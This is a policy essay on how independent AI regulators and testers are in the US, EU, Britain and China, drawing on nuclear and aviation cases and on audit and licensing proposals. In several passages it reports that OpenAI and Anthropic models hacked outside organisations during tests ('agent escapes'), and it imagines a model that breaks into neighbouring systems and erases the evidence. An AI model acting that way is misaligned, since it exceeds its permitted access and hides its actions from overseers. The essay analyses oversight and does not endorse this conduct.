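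Eight days later the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Of these, 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centres that American companies run there. The department put the value at tens of billions of dollars and said the deal secured America's place as the leading AI power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor whether Qatar keeps to the security conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips remotely. A bureau inspector who found a serious breach would endanger a sale that the department itself had negotiated.

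### Voluntary tests with secret results

Testing under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, relies on developers' consent. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's lead. The earlier draft asked developers for access to their models 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version asks for access no more than 30 days before release.

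The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the framework works. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, helps set the threshold and decides which models reach it. The government then asks the developer of such a model for access up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives no public definition of the models it covers and no public criteria for choosing the partners.

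The Federation's main objection is that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments, because they do not depend on money from AI developers. This would add technical checks but give foreign customers no more information, since the tests would stay classified.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could teach attackers to do the same. But the government has also kept the framework itself confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. Publishing the framework would reveal no hacking methods, and it would let an importing state find out whether a model had gone through the process and whether anyone had looked at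 dangers other than cyberattacks.

The framework is also less voluntary than it looks, because developers may legally refuse to take part but all of them saw what Commerce did to Anthropic that June. The implied threat gives the government leverage, and perhaps a chance to get dangerous models fixed before release. But because it is unwritten, developers cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has applied the same standard to everyone.

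### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments. Each company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

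The measures are sensible, but the wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt them. The official says government lawyers would have struck out both words, because the committee's own agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it involved a lot of self-policing.

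The companies met the Super Intelligence Force on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor even if it received no report for two years.

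The companies also choose and pay their auditors. The published commitments do not require auditors to send their findings to CAISSI, publish them or share them with foreign customers. An auditor that found a model breaking into outside systems would report it to the board, whose members have a duty to shareholders.

The task force has no evident legal power to enforce the accord. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is also responsible for coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. CAISSI could examine an audit only if the company agreed to share it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might have a case if a company advertised an audit that never took place. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president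 can also dismiss any commissioner who brings a case he dislikes.

Congress could turn the commitments into law, and the accord's signatories accept that this may eventually make sense. An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers of the most advanced models to have a licensed auditor overseen by CAISI, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in July that a dispute over limiting state AI laws had left the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

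Commerce could act sooner because it decides what a package needs to get on the export menu. It could require a completed audit of the model by an auditor the developer did not choose, and a published summary that foreign buyers could read. Companies could still sell abroad without an audit, but American diplomats would not recommend the product.

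## How far the nuclear and aviation experience applies to AI developers

The NRC could have refused to license the Philippine reactor, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX. American law does not require a licence to release an AI model, so no agency can refuse one. Commerce stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026 by issuing an order, so officials first had to decide to act. Under a licensing system, they could have withheld approval because of a doubt about safety, as Japan's NRA did when the owner of Tsuruga 2 could not rule out an active fault.

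Nuclear and aviation regulators also had agreed limits to enforce. Areva's steel had to pass an impact test, and airliners were supposed to be designed so that no single broken part could destroy them. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit on how much an AI model may help with a cyberattack. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, but does not set a limit for those risks. The American threshold for cyber abilities is classified. When ASN accepted steel that had failed its test, it had to admit the failure and explain the exception. An AI regulator under pressure could lower its demands without breaking any published limit, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

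AI models, however, are easier to test than reactor parts. Areva had to cut up three domes to learn about two others. An outside tester can send thousands of requests over the internet to a model hosted on the developer's computers, without damaging it or visiting a factory. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute found. An importing state can therefore look for faults itself, at far less cost than reviewing a reactor. But the developer holds the training data and its own test results, and it can refuse to let outsiders test a version that lacks the usual safeguards.

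Harm from AI is also less likely to stay abroad. If a model is good at breaking into computers, criminals anywhere can use it, including against the developer's own country. In the weak pressure vessel example, a home state that ignores harm to foreigners delivers the vessel because its expected loss is $110 million and stopping would cost $200 million. If a fifth of the same $51 billion in harm fell at home, its expected loss would rise to about $202 million, just enough to make stopping worthwhile. The home state has this added reason to act only when a fault can cause harm anywhere. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Khmer, nearly all the victims will be in Cambodia, and the developer's government has little more reason to act than the NRC had in 1980.

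The Emirati regulator took 18 months to decide whether construction could begin on the Barakah reactors, which are meant to run for decades. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that time, so a design certificate like the one the NRC gave the Korean reactor would soon be out of date. It would make more sense for a regulator to check how the developer tests every version, and to run separate tests on the most capable ones.

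Fast replacement also makes faults easier to correct. Areva estimated that replacing the bottom dome at Flamanville would take 86 months. A developer can correct a hosted model for all its customers at once, or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A regulator is therefore under less pressure to accept a fault discovered late. If customers have downloaded a model's weights, however, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change or delete their copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, so any useful check on such a model has to come before release.

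The United States also has several leading AI developers, whereas France and South Korea each had one company selling reactors abroad. Stopping Areva's product meant endangering a whole national industry. Washington could keep two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks while OpenAI and Google continued to sell theirs. Rivals may report each other's faults, but they have a strong reason to release models quickly, and their rivalry does not protect against a weak rule that they all want.

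### A faulty model on the export menu

Suppose a foreign health ministry buys an American package from Commerce's export menu, including a hosted model that helps staff manage hospital records. A public tester then discovers that the model, when asked to fix a slow database, sometimes breaks into neighbouring systems and erases the evidence. The example is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

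Getting authority to examine an AI model and detecting a fault in it are smaller obstacles than they were with the reactor at Napot Point. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, and the UK's AI Security Institute can both examine the model if the developer agrees. The EU's AI Office can demand access if the developer also sells the model in Europe. The two cases differ more when it comes to publishing the fault and stopping the model.

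| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about the fault | No federal rule names anyone | The AI Office, once the fault causes a serious incident | No general rule names anyone |
| Who may publish it | CAISI, if the White House lets it resume publishing | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The institute, as part of a government department |
| Who can stop the model | Commerce, through export controls | The Commission, within the EU market | No AI regulator, though regulators of particular products may act in Britain |

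In the American case, CAISI would probably tell the developer and its own superiors, but it has no duty to tell the health ministry. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a fault that a tester finds before anyone is hurt would usually not count as one. Commerce could stop the model if it judged the model a threat to American security, but erased hospital records in another country might not count as such a threat.

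The European duty to report also starts with an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the legal requirement to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that shows how to comply. The code requires them to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists what counts as serious, including deaths, severe harm to health and major cybersecurity breaches. A test result alone would probably not trigger the duty.

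If Brussels did force a correction, the developer would probably make it everywhere, because it would have little reason to maintain a faulty version for other customers. The health ministry could then be protected without learning of the fault. But if the ministry had downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own computers, no foreign government could stop it from using the faulty version. Its only protection would be a published report of the fault, so the halt on CAISI's reports is most harmful to customers who use downloaded models.

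### An importing regulator with legal powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the main safety regulator for advanced models outside the countries that make most of them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may then ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

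The office would rather start with technical talks with developers than with fines, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice". If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. This could fix a fault much faster than a court case. Christoph warns, though, that if the first talks end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

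The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Areva's Chinese customer, by comparison, waited months to hear about the carbon in the steel.

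*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

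The Commission's weak point here may be its authority, as the NRC's was in 1980. The AI Act exempts some research, and the models did the damage during tests. The people Bloomberg spoke to thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If it does not, the Commission could be unable to regulate the most capable models at the stage when developers know least about them.

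The office also has few staff for its job. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a European think tank, that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts can help. But Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used. FAA engineers were in a similar position when they relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

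The AI Office is not separate from promotion either. The Commission also promotes the use of AI, and the office's lead scientific adviser works on "innovation and adoption" as well as testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This is a mild form of the dual mandate, but it may matter more if Europe develops a large AI exporter.

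### Tariff threats from Washington

On July 23, 2026, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day, Trump opened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs on European goods, accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The EU's AI Office gained its power to fine AI developers on August 2.

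The dispute was about competition law, but the same Commission enforces the AI Act. Tariffs would also hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with either law. Some Americans consider the pressure a fair response to discrimination. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, set out the grounds for a trade investigation if talks about the Digital Markets Act failed. A law that mostly affects large platforms will mostly affect American companies, whatever legislators intended, and so will rules for the most advanced AI models.

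Some evidence suggests that the threats work. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, citing the Financial Times, reports that tariff threats have influenced how the Commission handles cases against American companies, and that one official spoke of avoiding needless provocation. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, denied that Brussels avoids opening investigations because of the threats, and the Google fine supports him. The Commission seems to be still acting, but choosing its cases and timing more carefully.

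An importing regulator can face pressure from the exporter's government even when its own government has no exporter to promote. The French nuclear regulator joined its British and Finnish counterparts in criticising the EPR, even though France was exporting the reactor. The American government, by contrast, has treated European enforcement as a trade dispute, and CAISI's mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign rules. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic despite this, it will give good evidence of its independence from the American government.

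### France and Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is a better test of whether Europe would be strict with one of its own companies. It is often described as the only serious European competitor to the leading American developers. *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's version of a Politico investigation, reports that Macron offered to phone large French companies whose support Mistral needed for a deal with Nvidia. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales then expressed interest. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, was an early investor. The European Union put money into a €3 billion funding round that Mistral announced in September 2026, so it now has a financial interest in a company that its AI Office regulates.

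France has repeatedly sought lighter AI rules. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, also argued against strict rules. The final Act made the rules binding but exempted openly released models from some of the paperwork unless they posed systemic risks. This exemption suited Mistral, which released many of its models openly.

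In 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined executives from Airbus, BNP Paribas and other companies in asking for a pause to the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. That November the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a 12-month freeze on the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring (CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). By January France was looking for allies to make deeper changes, though Bertuzzi reports that other countries were sceptical (*France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*, 2026).

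France got part of what it wanted. The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules until December 2027, but the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which apply directly to Mistral, began on time. Capture would be hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Mistral clearly wanted a delay, but so did Germany and much of European industry, and a government could sincerely think that companies needed more time.

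Enforcement from Brussels gives the AI Office some protection from France. No French minister can dismiss its head or cut its budget, and member states must agree to any change in its powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that recent amendments also gave the office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. French authorities therefore do not supervise Mistral's own chatbot. A separate ministry in Paris would have offered less protection. The EU's investment weakens this arrangement, and the Commission could reduce the damage by publishing what it asks Mistral and Mistral's American rivals.

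### A British testing body with influence but no powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a position closer to CAISI's. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes AI and seeks investment from the companies the institute tests. On the same day in February 2025, the department changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced a partnership with Anthropic.

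The institute cannot order a developer to do anything, but Transformer describes it as more influential than its American counterpart, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties could make ministers listen to a warning from the institute, but could also make it awkward for the institute to publish one while they were negotiating an investment.

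The weaknesses that developers list in their safety documents show that the institute can find faults in the latest American models. They are weaker evidence of whether it would publish a serious fault over a developer's objections. Most of the leading models it tests are also foreign, so it has rarely had to judge a British company that ministers were promoting abroad. For now its work resembles the Emirati regulator's inspections at Doosan, except that the Emirati regulator could refuse a licence.

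### China registers models at home and promotes them abroad

China comes closer to licensing. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. The seven agencies that issued the rules include the state planning commission and the industry ministry, which both promote the technology. The rules give equal weight to development and security.

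Much of the assessment concerns what a model says. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrets, and for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. This gives officials an agreed pass mark, which American and European regulators lack. But a model could pass and still be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

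The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could sell a model only to foreigners without registering it. Similarly, the NRC's export rule covers only risks within the United States. The Chinese government also promotes Chinese AI abroad. In July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance that included sharing the technology with developing countries. Chinese companies release many of their best models as downloadable weights, which a Chinese regulator could not recall. A ministry in another country should not treat registration in China as evidence that a model is safe to connect to its hospitals.

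### Proposals for stronger oversight

The most modest American proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the testing centre's existing duties into law and set its budget at $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. The centre had about $15 million this year, including part of a federal loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that on the proposed budget the centre could do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and moved the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department.

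Hanretty and Koop found that regulators with more legal protection tend to be more independent in practice, so a statute would probably help, at least by making the centre harder to abolish. But the White House removed Collin Burns after four days, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress would struggle to protect a director from dismissal by the President. A duty to publish findings by a fixed date would be more reliable, because a new director would have to break the law openly to withhold a report.

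Other proposals would require approval before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Critics of licensing say that newcomers cannot afford the procedures that large developers can. This concern fits Stigler's view that established firms often wanted regulators to keep competitors out. A licence would also give officials more power than their tests currently justify.

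The Tsuruga case is the best argument for licensing, because the NRA did not have to prove that the fault was active. Licensing can still fail if the regulator lacks knowledge, and the 737 MAX is the best example, because the FAA had the power to refuse certification but did not know enough to use it. Licensing AI models would help most if it covered only the few most capable ones and the agency could test them itself. It would be particularly valuable for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. Giving the licensing role to the Energy Department would create another conflict of interest, because the department is a partner of AI companies.

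Private auditors, which the Great American AI Act would have required, could supply skills that governments lack. But South Korea's cable scandal shows the danger of letting suppliers arrange their own checks. Boeing's representatives also noticed the trouble with MCAS but were not required to tell the FAA.

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. An AI audit is harder to check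 than a pollution reading, because two competent testers may honestly disagree about a model. Random assignment and central payment would still remove an obvious reason for auditors to please the developer.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

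Sacks has some reason for suspicion. Anthropic could gain from rules that slow its competitors, and in September Mistral similarly accused some companies of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, and no government has adopted it. Sacks's charge is therefore a prediction for now, since no regulator has made a decision that could be called captured. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, he would need to show that the rules benefited Anthropic while harming the public, and that Anthropic's lobbying had caused them.

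Industry influence can also produce rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts mainly worried that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' influence over which questions governments consider. Blocking Amodei's law would not free AI policy from industry influence, since some companies would benefit from having no law.

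If the government employed the evaluators inside the laboratories and they reported to it directly, they would be more like the NRC inspectors stationed at nuclear plants than like Boeing's representatives. Giving the government the power to block training is riskier. In June 2026 presidential advisers and business leaders influenced what happened to Anthropic's models, and the same people could fight over how a new legal power is used. Congress could limit the danger by requiring a published finding before the government blocks a training run, and by letting the developer challenge it in court.
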